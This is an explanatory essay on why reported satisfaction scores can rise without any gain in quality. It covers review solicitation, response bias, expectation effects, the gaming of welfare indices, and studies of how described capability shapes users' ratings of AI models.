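# Raising reported satisfaction through expectations, framing and rating prompts

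## What a satisfaction rating records and where it can be moved

A satisfaction rating is a person's answer when asked to rate an experience, a service or their life. Hotels, app stores, employers and governments all collect these ratings. Close to 90% of the member states of the OECD, a body of mostly wealthy countries, gather data on life satisfaction. The rating is the person's *reported satisfaction*, which differs from their *underlying preference*, meaning what they want, so a score can rise even though nobody got more of what they wanted.

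Two equally good hotels can expect to end up with different ratings if only one asks its guests for reviews. In *The Pitfalls of Review Solicitation*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied hotels that joined a TripAdvisor programme for collecting reviews directly from guests after their stay. They matched the hotels' TripAdvisor and Expedia listings and compared how the ratings changed after the hotels joined. Joining raised the average TripAdvisor rating by 0.151 stars and the number of reviews by 34.3%. The study used more than 700,000 reviews of more than 500 hotels, and Expedia had no equivalent tool at the time, according to co-author Wang (2026). If the hotels had also improved their rooms when they joined, Expedia's guests would have noticed too, so the comparison would have removed most of that effect.

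Differences in ratings between sites can be harder to explain. *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb*, by Zervas, Proserpio and Byers, linked about 2,000 Airbnb listings to the same properties on TripAdvisor. The mean rating was 0.1 stars higher on Airbnb, and 14% more of the properties had 4.5 stars or above there. The order of the properties by rating also differed between the sites, with rank correlations in 2015 ranging from 0.05 in San Diego to 0.33 in Los Angeles. More generous grading by Airbnb guests can't explain this alone, because it would leave the order much the same. Airbnb hosts also rate their guests, which may discourage complaints, and the two sites may attract travellers with different tastes. Zervas and colleagues could not settle on one cause.

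### From an outcome to a published score

A hotel guest's rating forms in several steps. The guest has a stay of some quality, q, and compares it with a *reference point*, the standard they judge it by. This is often what they expected, e. The gap between what they expected and what they think they received is called *disconfirmation*. A high expectation can pull the rating up towards itself (assimilation) or push it down by making the stay look poor in comparison (contrast).

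The guest then forms a judgement. In *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, Schwarz and Strack (1999) argue that people have no stable inner level of satisfaction to report. They form a judgement on the spot from whatever information comes easily to mind, so context has pronounced effects. In a well-known 1983 example, Schwarz and Clore shifted people's ratings of their whole lives by asking them on sunny or rainy days, or after they had recalled good or bad events. Later studies have found mood effects that are generally minimal, if not nil, according to *The Cornerstone of Research on Subjective Well-Being*. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* argues that people usually give the question too little thought to weigh their lives carefully against several standards and combine the results, as the opposite view assumes. The real process is probably quicker than a step-by-step account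 suggests, and steadier than the 1999 chapter implies.

The judgement must then become a number, the rating r. Satisfaction is what psychologists call a construct, an abstract idea that nobody can measure directly, so researchers must first define it by some procedure. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 122 studies of chatbots and similar systems and found wide variety in both the constructs and the methods. Surveys of happiness also vary. In *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2008), the economists Frey and Stutzer quote an American survey that offers three answers, from "very happy" to "not too happy", and a worldwide one that asks for a number from one to ten. They expect answers to depend on the order and wording of the questions, the scale, and the respondent's mood.

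Two more things decide whether the rating ever reaches the average. Somebody may or may not ask person i for it: a = 1 if they do, a = 0 if they do not. The request itself is a *solicitation*. A person who receives one then answers with probability p. The site averages what comes in, and the score it can expect to publish is approximately

Σ a·p·r / Σ a·p

where the sums run over everyone who received the service, and r is the rating each of them would give if they answered. People who write without any request fit the same formula if we count an open review form as a standing request to everybody.

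This is a weighted average whose weights have nothing to do with quality. *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) gives the equivalent formula, with a single probability of taking part in place of a·p. It also shows that the expected score differs from the true average by the covariance between people's probability of taking part and their rating, divided by the mean probability. A low response rate therefore doesn't bias the score by itself, but it magnifies the bias that arises when the people more likely to answer would also give different ratings.

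Bethlehem calculates that the error can be at most 0.65 standard deviations of the ratings when 70% of people respond, which is about the response rate Statistics Netherlands gets in its regular surveys. For a Dutch web survey that 170,000 out of 12.8 million adults chose to fill in, the maximum is 8.61 standard deviations. No ordinary survey comes near that, because the few people who answer would have to be exactly the few who differ from the rest. But the maximum shows how little protection a large number of responses gives. Response rates can be even lower for surveys inside software products. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) reports a rate of around 0.6%, with both the rates and the answers differing between groups of users.

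In an invented example, a hotel has 100 guests, of whom 80 would give it five stars and 20 would give it two, so the average over all of them is 4.4. The hotel asks everyone for a rating. Pleased guests answer with probability 0.1 and displeased guests with probability 0.3, which gives an expected score of about (8 × 5 + 6 × 2) / 14, or 3.7. If a reminder raises the pleased guests' probability to 0.3 as well, the expected score rises to 4.4. If the hotel instead asks only the pleased guests, which is known as review gating, the score rises to 5.0. The guests' stays are the same in all three cases, but the reminder makes the score match the average over all guests, while review gating pushes it above that average. A score that rises without any improvement in quality is therefore not always distorted.

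### What can move while quality stays put

Only one of the five symbols, q, stands for something the person receives. A business can change e by describing its rooms more modestly or more grandly. It can change r while q and e stay the same by rewording the question or choosing another scale. The other two symbols depend on whom the business asks and who replies.

A natural experiment at Steam, a large store for PC games, isolates the effect of asking for a review. On October 30, 2019, Valve, which runs the store, began to prompt players to review games they had recently played. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Ask More, Hear Less*, inferred from 21.6 million reviews that the prompt first appears after about three hours of play. They compared reviews written just below and just above three hours of play in the same games, before and after the prompt was launched. Review counts just above three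 hours became 4.25 times those just below, and the share of positive reviews rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to the share just below. Valve does not publish the trigger, and reviews don't show whether the reviewer saw a prompt, so the estimate is for players who were probably eligible for one. Still, it is hard to see what else would have changed at three hours of play on that date.

The prompt also made the score a less reliable warning of problems. Chen and colleagues looked at months when reviews from the first two hours of play turned sharply worse, and checked whether a label with fixed boundaries, like those the store displays, would have changed as well. For reviews just above the threshold, the label would have changed in 42% of these downturns before the launch and 12% afterwards. For reviews just below it, the figures were 41% and 47%. This is partly because, when nearly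 every review is already positive, a given shift in the balance of praise and complaint moves the percentage less.

How satisfied people are can affect whether they answer a survey. Auerbach (2025), in *How many federal employees are not satisfied?*, examined a yearly survey sent to more than 1.7 million US government employees. In 2022 a third of them responded, and 31% of respondents were not satisfied with their organisation. That share was just under 35% when the survey opened and just under 27% when it closed six weeks later. Auerbach interprets the decline as a result of dissatisfied employees answering at twice the rate of satisfied ones, which left fewer of them to answer later. On that interpretation, only about 20% of the workforce was dissatisfied. The averaging formula then gives a dissatisfied share among respondents of (0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1), or 33%, which is close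 to the 31% observed. The expected share would be a little lower than 33% because the pool of dissatisfied employees yet to answer shrinks during the survey.

The survey's standard correction reweights respondents to match the whole workforce on traits such as age, agency and location. It moved the figure the other way, to 34%. Matching on those traits cannot remove the error if dissatisfaction itself drives people to respond. Auerbach's own estimate holds only if the ratio between the two response rates did not change abruptly over the six weeks. He defends this assumption as the simplest explanation of the data, but the survey alone cannot prove it. Nonrespondents can also be more contented than respondents, in which case the raw score is too low.

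Outsiders can also change who answers. Bethlehem describes a 2005 Dutch literary prize decided by an open vote on a website. More than 90,000 people voted, and 72% chose a new translation of the Bible that was not among the nominees, after Bible societies and a Christian broadcaster and newspaper campaigned for it.

Because many things affect a rating, it is easy to misidentify why it changed. Books that win prizes get lower ratings afterwards because the prize brings in different readers. The drop looks like an effect of raised expectations, but Balázs Kovács and Amanda Sharkey found that it disappeared in their statistical model once they accounted for shifting reader tastes and the rise in popularity, according to Chicago Booth.

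The last step, displaying the rating, can make a small change look larger. In the data that Zervas and colleagues collected, Airbnb and TripAdvisor both rounded average ratings to the nearest half star. With that rounding, a property whose average rises by 0.15, from 4.65 to 4.80, goes from 4.5 displayed stars to 5.

### Three changes behind the same rise

A satisfaction score may rise because people got more of what they wanted. They may also have got the same as before but feel better about it because they are judging it by a different standard. Or they may have got the same and feel the same, and only their answers or the set of people answering have changed. The published score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

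Expectations can change a rating by changing the standard people judge by, and so how they feel, or by changing only the answer they give. Suppose a hotel warns its guests that the street is noisy. One guest expects the noise, minds it less than they would have without the warning, and gives four stars. Another loses just as much sleep and is just as angry as they would have been without the warning, but also gives four stars because they think it unfair to mark down a hotel that was honest. A third might give four stars because the receptionist clearly hoped for a good review. This is a *demand effect*, a shift in answers caused by the respondent's guess at what the asker wants to hear. Because all three gave four stars, their ratings can't show which of these happened.

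Whether changing a person's standard leaves them better off depends on how we define welfare. The guest who was braced for noise gained something if welfare is how life feels, but nothing if it is getting what one wants, because they wanted quiet and the street was as loud as ever. Frey and Stutzer (2011), in *The use of happiness research for public policy*, point out that people disagree about this for their own lives. Some trust a reasoned evaluation in advance, others a look back over the whole, and others the experience as they live it. Each of these views favours a different measure.

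Standards also change without anyone trying to change them. *Hedonic adaptation* occurs when a lasting change in circumstances gradually has less effect on how a person feels. In one long-running data set that Frey and Stutzer cite, life satisfaction fell after a moderate disability and almost regained its old level within two years, but after a severe disability it did not. Part of such a recovery may be *rescaling*, a change in what a person means by a given number, so that part would be a change only in the answer, not in how the person feels. Frey and Stutzer ask whether a court should award lower damages to an accident victim who adapts quickly than to one who adapts slowly after the same injury. A court that looked only at reported satisfaction would have to award less to the victim who adapts quickly, which would give victims a reason to claim that they adapt slowly.

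### The score as a target

When a score brings rewards, anyone who can change it has a reason to do so in the easiest way. Valve tells developers that a game whose score falls below 40% is less likely to be featured. Zervas and colleagues suggest that Airbnb hosts may turn away guests who look risky, or create a new page for a property with too many bad reviews.

Frey and Stutzer apply this reasoning to governments. Several economists had proposed that states should maximise average happiness, now that surveys could measure it. Frey and Stutzer start from public choice theory, which assumes that politicians are as self-interested as everyone else. In their 2008 model, a government cares somewhat about the population's happiness, but also about the private benefits of office and its party's aims, and it switches to maximising votes when it risks losing an election. These motives lead it to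 maximise happiness only under very restrictive conditions. If the happiness index becomes an official goal, the government needs to raise the index rather than happiness itself.

A government that wants a higher satisfaction index can choose the weights of the index's components. It can exclude prisoners, the mentally ill or illegal residents from the survey, which sets a to 0 for people likely to give low ratings, and it can decide how to treat those who do not respond. If one index does not rise, the government can promote another. Citizens also have an incentive to distort the index, usually downward. If unhappy regions receive more money, people there gain by reporting a lower r than they feel. There is no reason to expect the two distortions to cancel.

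The evidence comes from statistics other than satisfaction ratings. In Britain in the 1980s, the headline unemployment figure depended on the number of people registered as claiming benefits. The rules affecting that figure changed many times, and all but one of the changes lowered the count. When entry to Europe's monetary union required budget deficits of no more than 3% of GDP, many governments resorted to accounting tricks. Frey and Stutzer connect these cases to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical relationship tends to collapse once people try to use it for control.

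Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, conclude without qualification that a national happiness index can no longer be trusted once it becomes a policy goal. The precedents don't fully support this. They establish that governments manipulate politically important numbers, but none involves a happiness survey or shows how large the distortion would be. Happiness surveys are also cheap, so a sceptic can repeat one that looks rigged. Frey and Stutzer grant this, but answer that the low cost also lets every interest group produce a rival index and confuse voters. They would keep the measurements, favour using several indicators in public debate, and see little reason for people to answer strategically while no policy depends on the result.

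A welfare target stated as one reported number, such as "raise average life satisfaction", can be met by improving people's lives, lowering the standards they judge them by, or surveying a sample that gives higher ratings. The OECD guidelines (2025) divide subjective well-being into people's evaluation of their lives, their feelings, and eudaimonia, roughly a sense of meaning and purpose, and a policy could raise one of these without the others. These problems arise even without bad intentions and outside government, as when a company pays bonuses based on customer ratings or a developer trains an AI system on user ratings.

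Frey and Stutzer suggest having an institution independent of the government, modeled on central banks, run the survey and keep its questions separate from particular policies, though they note that no one had yet tested how well such rules work. An independent office could keep the sample and the wording constant, but it could not control e, which a government can change by telling citizens what to expect from the coming year.

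## How expectations enter a satisfaction judgement

Telling people to expect less can raise their ratings or lower them, and businesses try both to lower expectations and to raise them. Amazon understates its delivery speed and some restaurants exaggerate the wait for a table, while doctors hang their diplomas on the wall and AT&T's credit card business deliberately raised its customers' expectations. These examples come from *When Do Customers Get What They Expect?* (Habel, Alavi and colleagues, 2016), which found that marketing researchers also gave conflicting advice. The advice conflicts because a high expectation is harder to meet, which lowers satisfaction, but also makes the same service look better, which raises it.

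### Disconfirmation, assimilation and contrast

The standard account of how satisfaction forms comes from the marketing scholar Richard Oliver's *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980). In this model, satisfaction rises when a product does better than expected (positive disconfirmation) and falls when it does worse (negative disconfirmation). Satisfaction then influences the customer's attitude and intention to buy again. Oliver tested the model in a two-stage field study of a flu inoculation, and the results supported it both for people who had the injection and for people who did not.

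In Oliver's version of this model, satisfaction depends on the expectation itself as well as on disconfirmation, the gap between expectation and experience. If only the gap mattered, lowering expectations would always raise satisfaction, but the expectation's direct effect means it may not.

Assimilation theories predict that this separate effect is positive. Schiebler (2019), in *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth*, describes two explanations. The first relies on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when two of their beliefs clash. A diner who expected a fine meal and got a mediocre one can reduce the discomfort by deciding that the meal was better than it first seemed. The second is that people treat an expectation as a hypothesis and look for evidence that confirms it. A diner who has read glowing reviews notices the attentive waiter more than the lukewarm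 soup.

Contrast works in the opposite direction. When customers notice a gap between what they expected and what they got, or are surprised by it, they exaggerate it, so a slightly disappointing meal seems terrible. Disconfirmation requires only that they compare the two accurately. In both cases, a higher expectation lowers the rating. Schiebler found very little evidence that contrast has a separate effect on satisfaction, apart from an early study by Cardozo in 1965.

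### The net effect of an expectation

One equation can hold both effects:

r = a + bq + ce + d(q − e)

As before, r is the rating, q the quality and e the expectation. The constant a is just a starting level here and has nothing to do with the a that marked who was asked for a rating. The weight b is the effect of quality on its own, c is the strength of assimilation, and d is the weight of the gap between quality and expectation. Collecting the terms gives

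r = a + (b + d)q + (c − d)e

so one extra point of expectation changes the rating by c − d if quality stays the same.

If c is 0.3 and d is 0.5, the net effect is −0.2, so a business that lowers expectations by one point raises its rating by 0.2. If c is 0.5 and d is 0.3, the same change lowers its rating by 0.2. "Promise less" is therefore good advice only where d is larger than c.

The second form of the equation also shows why the question has been hard to settle. An experimenter who varies the expectation and records the rating learns only the difference c − d. If the rating doesn't move, both effects may be absent, or both may be strong and cancel out. To separate them, the experimenter must also measure something else, such as how well people think the product performed.

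Even that would not show whether the expectation changed how people felt or only the answer they gave, as it did for some of the guests on the noisy street.

### Why falling short may cost more

Economists came to reference points through the study of choice. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. The reference point is usually what a person already has, but Kahneman and Tversky allowed that it could be an expectation. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin built a general model on that possibility in 2006. For a person who expects one definite outcome, it comes to

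u = m(q) + g(m(q) − m(e))

where u is utility, m is the ordinary value of an outcome, and g is the extra pleasure or pain of a gain or loss. In the simplest version, g multiplies losses by a number λ times as large as the one it applies to gains, with λ greater than 1.

This model has a counterpart to d but none to c, so a lower expectation always makes a given outcome better for the person. Kőszegi and Rabin also assume that people's expectations are rational. A seller in their model can't lower expectations at will by talking the product down, because customers would recognise the understatement.

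Utility in these models is meant to explain choices, so applying it to questionnaire answers requires a further assumption. Consumer researchers often make that assumption. An Encyclopedia.pub entry, for example, uses prospect theory to explain how customers judge a product against their expectations. Kopalle and Lehmann (2006), in *Setting Quality Expectations When Entering a Market*, get a similar asymmetry by including the squared gap between performance and expectation in their satisfaction equation, with a negative weight. With invented weights of 1 on the gap and −0.1 on its square, beating an expectation by two points raises satisfaction by 1.6, while missing it by two points lowers satisfaction by 2.4.

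The asymmetry changes what a seller should promise. Let the gap have weight d when quality beats the expectation and λd when it falls short. An extra point of expectation then changes the rating by c − d when the expectation is below the true quality, and by c − λd when it is above. If c lies between d and λd, the rating rises as the expectation approaches the true quality from below and falls once the expectation exceeds it, so the rating is highest when people expect exactly what they get.

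For example, if c = 0.3, d = 0.2, λ = 2 and a product's quality is 6, the terms that involve the expectation add up to 1.6 when customers expect 4, 1.8 when they expect 6, and 1.6 when they expect 8. With these values, an honest description earns the best rating. If c is smaller than d, the best rating comes from the lowest promise that customers will believe, and if c is larger than λd, it comes from the highest.

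### Evidence on which effect wins

In an early experiment, reported in *Consumer Dissatisfaction*, Anderson (1973) gave people descriptions that promised different levels of quality, then had them judge the same pen. When the description far exceeded the pen's real quality, people could rate the pen less favourably than when the exaggeration was somewhat smaller. If moderate exaggeration raises ratings, a straight line with a single value of c − d can't easily account for this result, but a curve that bends downwards can. The experiment's result compares larger exaggerations with smaller ones, so it doesn't establish that an accurate description would have produced the highest ratings.

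The certainty of an expectation seems to matter as well as its level. In earlier research on how much people like foods and other stimuli, people usually showed contrast if they had first sampled other stimuli for comparison, and assimilation if a label or advertisement had told them what to expect. Zellner, Strickhouser and Tornow (2004), in *Disconfirmed hedonic expectations produce perceptual contrast, not assimilation*, found both effects using only verbal labels, with the size of the gap between expectation and experience held constant. Labels that conveyed certainty produced assimilation, which Zellner and colleagues attribute to social influence on the ratings. They found contrast when people judged only by how pleasant the stimulus seemed to them.

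If they are right, some of what looks like assimilation is close to a demand effect. A person who has been told confidently that a drink is delicious may hesitate to rate it poorly, so the build-up could raise their rating even if it made the drink taste worse to them. This should make us careful about experiments in which the researcher gives participants a glowing description and asks for a rating a few minutes later.

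Habel and colleagues studied when each effect is stronger. They thought assimilation, which they call a placebo effect, would be strongest in people who cannot or do not want to examine a service closely, because such people fall back on what they already believe. In their first study, 327 cinema-goers reported their expectations just before a film and rated it online afterwards. Those whose expectations were one standard deviation higher thought the film was 0.27 standard deviations better, and this raised their satisfaction by about 0.21. The direct effect of the higher expectation was −0.08. The two add up to about +0.13, so assimilation was the larger effect for the average customer.

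The net effect varied widely with how well people said they notice when a product falls short of their expectations. It was 0.67 for someone at the bottom of the seven-point scale and roughly zero for someone at the top. The average score on this scale was 5.7, so expectations mattered little for most of the cinema-goers. The net effect also fell with how closely people had followed the film, from 0.53 at the bottom of that scale to −0.17 at the top. But people follow a film more closely when they are enjoying it, as Habel and colleagues acknowledge, so this measure partly reflects enjoyment as well as attention.

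Cinema-goers with higher expectations may also be more satisfied simply because they know their own tastes. Someone who expects to love a horror film is often right. The second study avoids this problem by assigning expectations at random. Habel and colleagues had 129 people read three online reviews that either praised or criticised the competence of a restaurant's staff, then watch a video, just under two minutes long, of a waitress serving two guests. Half were asked to pay close attention and got a 15-second break to think. The other half had to count how often the guests made eye contact, which left them less able to judge the service.

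Good reviews raised distracted viewers' ratings of the waitress's competence by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered attentive viewers' ratings by 0.35. Habel and colleagues conclude that managers should raise expectations where customers are neither able nor motivated to evaluate the service. ESMT Berlin's summary for managers, *When do customers get what they expect?*, repeats this advice and recommends "under promise, over deliver" only for services that customers can easily evaluate.

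The experiment supports only part of this. For distracted viewers, the higher opinion of the waitress added 0.25 to satisfaction with the restaurant, but the direct effect of the good reviews was −0.44, for a net effect of −0.19. For attentive viewers, the net effect was −0.66. On these estimates, high expectations lowered satisfaction in both groups, though less among distracted viewers. The estimates are imprecise because each of the four conditions had only about 32 people, and the direct effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This was the only one of the three studies to randomise expectations, and it doesn't show that raising them increases satisfaction.

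In the third study, Habel and colleagues surveyed 3,704 airline customers and compared their spending with the airline in the 12 months before and after a flight. High expectations went with faster growth in spending only among people who reported putting almost no effort into evaluating the flight. There was no clear effect for everyone else. These results concern purchases, and the study did not test the two opposing effects on satisfaction.

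Schiebler's meta-analysis gives a broader picture. It combines 82 samples with 19,102 people in total and finds an average correlation of .29 between expectations and satisfaction. The correlation depends on how researchers collected the data:

| Type of study | Samples | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 82 | .29 |
| Surveys that measured everything after use | 22 | .40 |
| Surveys that measured expectations before use | 34 | .27 |
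| Experiments | 26 | .18 |
| Laboratory settings | 30 | .19 |
| Field settings | 52 | .34 |
| Products | 36 | .23 |
| Services | 46 | .33 |

Surveys taken after use are the least trustworthy, because they ask people to remember what they expected, and a happy customer may wrongly remember having expected great things. Measuring expectations beforehand removes this problem, but not the problem that people know their own tastes. Experiments that set expectations at random remove both. Some of the experiments in Schiebler's group varied only the product's performance, so even the .18 correlation does not measure only c − d. It is probably the best estimate available, and it means expectations account for about 3% of the variation in satisfaction.

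On average, then, assimilation is the stronger effect, but by a small margin. It may be somewhat stronger outside the laboratory, where people are more confident in their expectations because they have formed them from experience. The difference between products and services also makes sense if people rely on expectations when quality is hard to judge, since a consultation is harder to assess than a kettle. At the extreme, someone who buys hand sanitiser can't tell whether it works, so they have little except their expectation to judge it by.

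How well people think a product performed matters far more to their satisfaction than their expectations do, with a correlation of .65. Schiebler's own experiment, in the same thesis, found that satisfaction depended on the product's performance and that expectations had no effect. A seller choosing between improving a product and adjusting its description should normally expect the improvement to raise satisfaction more.

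Disconfirmation also correlates highly with satisfaction, at .60, which has often served as support for Oliver's model, but Schiebler doubts that it shows much. Most studies measure disconfirmation by asking customers whether the product was better or worse than expected, usually at the same time as they ask about satisfaction. People who liked the product may say "better than expected" just because they liked it. If they were comparing the product with an earlier expectation, those who had expected more should report less positive disconfirmation, but expectations and disconfirmation had a slightly positive correlation, at .12. In 11 of the studies, disconfirmation and satisfaction correlated at .80 or more, which is about what we would expect from two measurements of the same thing.

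The correlations behind the average also vary widely between studies. *Expectancy-disconfirmation and consumer satisfaction* (Schiebler, Lee and Brodbeck, 2025), a later version of this work, lists the individual results in its supplement, *Quantification and Moderator Analysis of Different Types of Disconfirmation Scales*. Two laboratory experiments by Ross and Kraft on goods have correlations of −.16 and −.22, while three samples from a laboratory experiment by Choi and Mattila on services have correlations between .29 and .39. Because the results vary this much, a business can't infer from the average how its own ratings would change, and would have to test it.

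### When people state or choose their own expectations

Asking people what they expect can change their ratings. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Great Expectations Effect* describes five field studies by the marketing professors Chezy Ofir and Itamar Simonson. Researchers asked some customers about their expectations as they entered a supermarket and had them rate the visit as they left. These customers gave lower ratings than a control group who had answered no questions beforehand. It made no difference whether the first question was about overall satisfaction or about details such as the politeness of the staff.

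To find the reason, Ofir and Simonson asked shoppers to rate a well-regarded company, a poorly regarded company or the supermarket itself before they went in. Those who had rated the poorly regarded company gave the supermarket higher marks afterwards than the other two groups. Whatever the first question brought to mind seems to have become the standard for judging the visit. In another study, people read an invented newspaper article about a store that was about to open. Those who had first stated their expectations of the store rated it lower than those who had not, even though nobody had shopped there.

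Asking about expectations beforehand probably raises d in the equation, because it makes people compare the visit with a standard they would otherwise have ignored. A supermarket that falls slightly short of that standard then loses more satisfaction than it would have without the question. In the cinema study and the 34 before-and-after samples in Schiebler's meta-analysis, people stated their expectations in advance, which may have increased the weight of the gap being measured. Surveys conducted only afterwards avoid this problem but rely on people's memory of what they expected. Researchers can at least measure the question's effect by including a control group that answers no questions beforehand, as in the supermarket study.

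A low expectation can also fail to protect satisfaction because people judge the outcome by something other than that expectation. Cho and Johar (2011), in *Attaining Satisfaction*, had students choose a target return of between 6% and 20% for an imaginary investment and then pick stocks. The researchers rigged the results so that everyone hit their target almost exactly. Students with low targets rated their satisfaction at 6.53 on a nine-point scale, and those with high targets at 7.85, so satisfaction did not depend only on the gap between target and result.

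This is not surprising by itself, because the students with low targets also earned less. But when Cho and Johar reminded students of their target, satisfaction in the low group rose by almost a point to 7.46, close to the 7.72 in the high group, even though the reminder did not change the return. Cho and Johar's explanation is that students with low targets had been comparing their return with the 20% they might have earned, and the reminder made them compare it with their target. A business that has made a modest promise can therefore gain by repeating it just before asking for a rating.

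Drawing attention to an expectation lowered the supermarket shoppers' ratings but raised the investors'. The investors had met their targets, so reminding them of these targets replaced a standard they had missed with one they had reached. The shoppers were probably comparing an ordinary visit with something better than they would otherwise have had in mind.

People can also manage their own expectations. Kopalle and Lehmann (2001) studied what they call disconfirmation sensitivity, or how strongly a person's satisfaction reacts when a product does better or worse than expected. In a laboratory experiment and a field study, more sensitive people had lower expectations, while perfectionists had higher ones. They interpret the lower expectations as a strategy, in which people who know they take disappointment badly expect less in order to be more satisfied later.

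The interpretation is plausible, although a pessimist might have low expectations without planning to. Kopalle and Lehmann also found preliminary signs of a separate "as-if" expectation, which people use to judge a product afterwards. It can differ from what they think will happen. For example, someone might be fairly sure of getting a job and still tell themselves that they won't. If some people judge products this way, a survey of their predictions won't measure the standard they use, and a seller will have less control over that standard than the equation suggests.

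### The cost of a modest promise

Even where low expectations raise ratings, they make people less likely to try the product. Suppose the probability that someone tries it is 1 / (1 + exp(−V)), where V = −4 + 0.8e. If people expect a quality of 6, 69% of them try it. If the seller lowers that expectation to 4, only 31% do. With c = 0.3 and d = 0.5, as in the earlier example, this raises the average rating by 0.4, but the seller loses more than half the customers. The rating doesn't reflect this loss, because people who never tried the product don't rate it.

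Kopalle and Lehmann's 2006 paper works out what a profit-seeking firm should do about this when it enters a new market. In their model, customers form an expectation

e = wI + (1 − w)q

where I is the quality the firm advertises, q is the true average quality, which they can partly learn from other sources, and w is how much they rely on the advertising. The expectation and the price determine how many people buy in the first period. Buyers then experience the product, and their satisfaction depends on its quality and on the gap. In the second period, satisfaction makes them more likely to buy again. They also update their expectation, moving it part of the way towards the quality they experienced.

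According to the model, firms should usually overstate quality, especially when customers rely little on advertising, because exaggeration then hardly raises their expectations, or when customers like the product regardless of its exact quality. Understatement can be the best policy when customers react strongly to disappointment, when they take advertising at face value, as they may for a well-known firm, and when most of the profit comes from later sales.

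To test the model, Kopalle and Lehmann looked at deceptive advertising cases from 1996 to 2002 at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. As the model predicts, they found more deception among unknown firms and among firms whose customers were more satisfied than the industry average. However, these are only the cases that reached the regulator, which may not pursue all kinds of firms equally. In an experiment, business students' choices also mostly matched the model, except that the students wanted to promise more when advertising was effective. Under the model, firms should promise less in that situation because customers will hold them to what they promise.

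The model's satisfaction equation has a term for the gap but none for assimilation, so the choice may look more balanced than it is. If c is larger than d, as it seems to be on average, a bigger promise raises both the number of people who try the product and the ratings they give. The seller then faces no trade-off, at least until the exaggeration is large enough to turn people against the product, as happened with Anderson's pen. Ratings in such a market would reward overselling, so worries about expectation management should also cover businesses that promise too much.

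### Honest expectations and deliberate underselling

A seller who gives an accurate forecast moves e towards q, whether e was too high or too low. The main benefit to customers is that they can choose and prepare better. If a hotel warns people about street noise before they book, light sleepers can stay elsewhere and others can bring earplugs. Ratings then rise because more guests get what they want. If the hotel gives the same warning at check-in, when guests can no longer cancel, it may still help them prepare, but it comes too late to help them choose a quieter hotel. The same is true when a developer warns users about an AI system's errors only after they have come to depend on it.

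Deliberate underselling means giving a worse forecast than the one the seller believes. A restaurant that expects a table to be free in 25 minutes might tell a couple to expect 45. If they stay, they are pleasantly surprised and may enjoy the evening more, so the tactic has some value to them if welfare is how life feels. But a couple who might happily have waited 25 minutes could go home because 45 is too long, or go for a walk and miss their table. The restaurant has improved the mood of the people who stay by withholding information that customers needed.

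It can be hard to tell underselling from caution by looking at one promise. A restaurant can't know exactly when a table will be free, and a late table causes more trouble than an early one, so it has a decent reason to leave some margin. The difference appears over many promises. If a restaurant quotes a wait of "about 45 minutes", some tables should be ready later than that as well as earlier. If nearly all are ready within 30, the estimate is padded. The restaurant could keep its margin and be honest about it by saying that the wait is usually 25 minutes and almost never more than 45. Newcomers would then know as much as regulars, who otherwise learn to subtract the padding.

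## Experiments on expectations of AI systems

People usually have some expectations of an AI model before they use it, if only from its name or its place on a leaderboard. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such expectations survive use. In the study, 162 people in the United States each worked with one of six language models after reading a landing page that described it accurately, as better than it was (oversold) or as worse than it was (undersold). Oversold users began with a higher opinion of their model than undersold users, and according to the paper, part of that difference remained after three tasks. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), by contrast, participants thought better of a travel assistant after using it if its description had led them to expect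 little.

### One model, three descriptions

Morabito and colleagues used three models from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family, and sorted each family into a bottom, middle and top tier using public rankings. They assigned each participant one model to use and, separately, a model from the same family to read about, so someone using GPT-3.5 might read that they were about to use GPT-5. The description gave the model's name, release year, and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. Each pairing of real and described tier occurred equally often, so the oversold, matched and undersold groups had 54 people each.

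Participants used the model to recreate a picture, to write a message applying for a sales job, and to invent funny acronyms, with a $10 bonus for the best entry in each task. Before and after the session they rated how useful and easy to use the model was, and how intelligent it seemed. Their average ratings before use were:

| Description | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Perceived intelligence (1–7) |
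|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Matched | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

Most of the difference in perceived intelligence comes from underselling. The undersold group rated intelligence 0.54 points lower than the matched group did, while the oversold group rated it only 0.13 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

The description had no clear effect on the quality of people's work, which GPT-5 graded against a set of criteria. Each step up in the model's real tier raised the grade by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step from undersold to matched to oversold raised it by 0.14, which was not statistically significant. The reported p-value of 0.276 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.39, so overselling may still have helped a little.

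People did work differently depending on the description, at least on the acronyms. Oversold users sent more messages, kept them shorter, and submitted acronyms closer to the model's wording. Undersold users waited longer between messages and more often built on the model's suggestions. Morabito and colleagues think the oversold users kept asking for something their model could not deliver.

### What a change in ratings leaves out

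After use, the undersold group's ratings rose, the oversold group's fell, and the matched group's fell slightly. The undersold group started lower, so its ratings could rise and still be the lowest. The rise therefore doesn't show that underselling a model leads to higher final ratings.

The paper's main claim is that the gap between the two groups persisted after use, but it gives no average rating after use for each group and no statistical test of the remaining gap. It shows each group's average change in a chart without reporting the numbers, and its appendix gives ratings before and after use only for all 162 people together. On perceived intelligence, the oversold group started 0.67 points ahead. As a made-up example, if undersold users' ratings then rose by 0.3 and oversold users' fell by 0.2, the oversold group would still finish 0.17 ahead. If the changes were 0.5 and 0.3 instead,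 the undersold group would finish 0.13 ahead.

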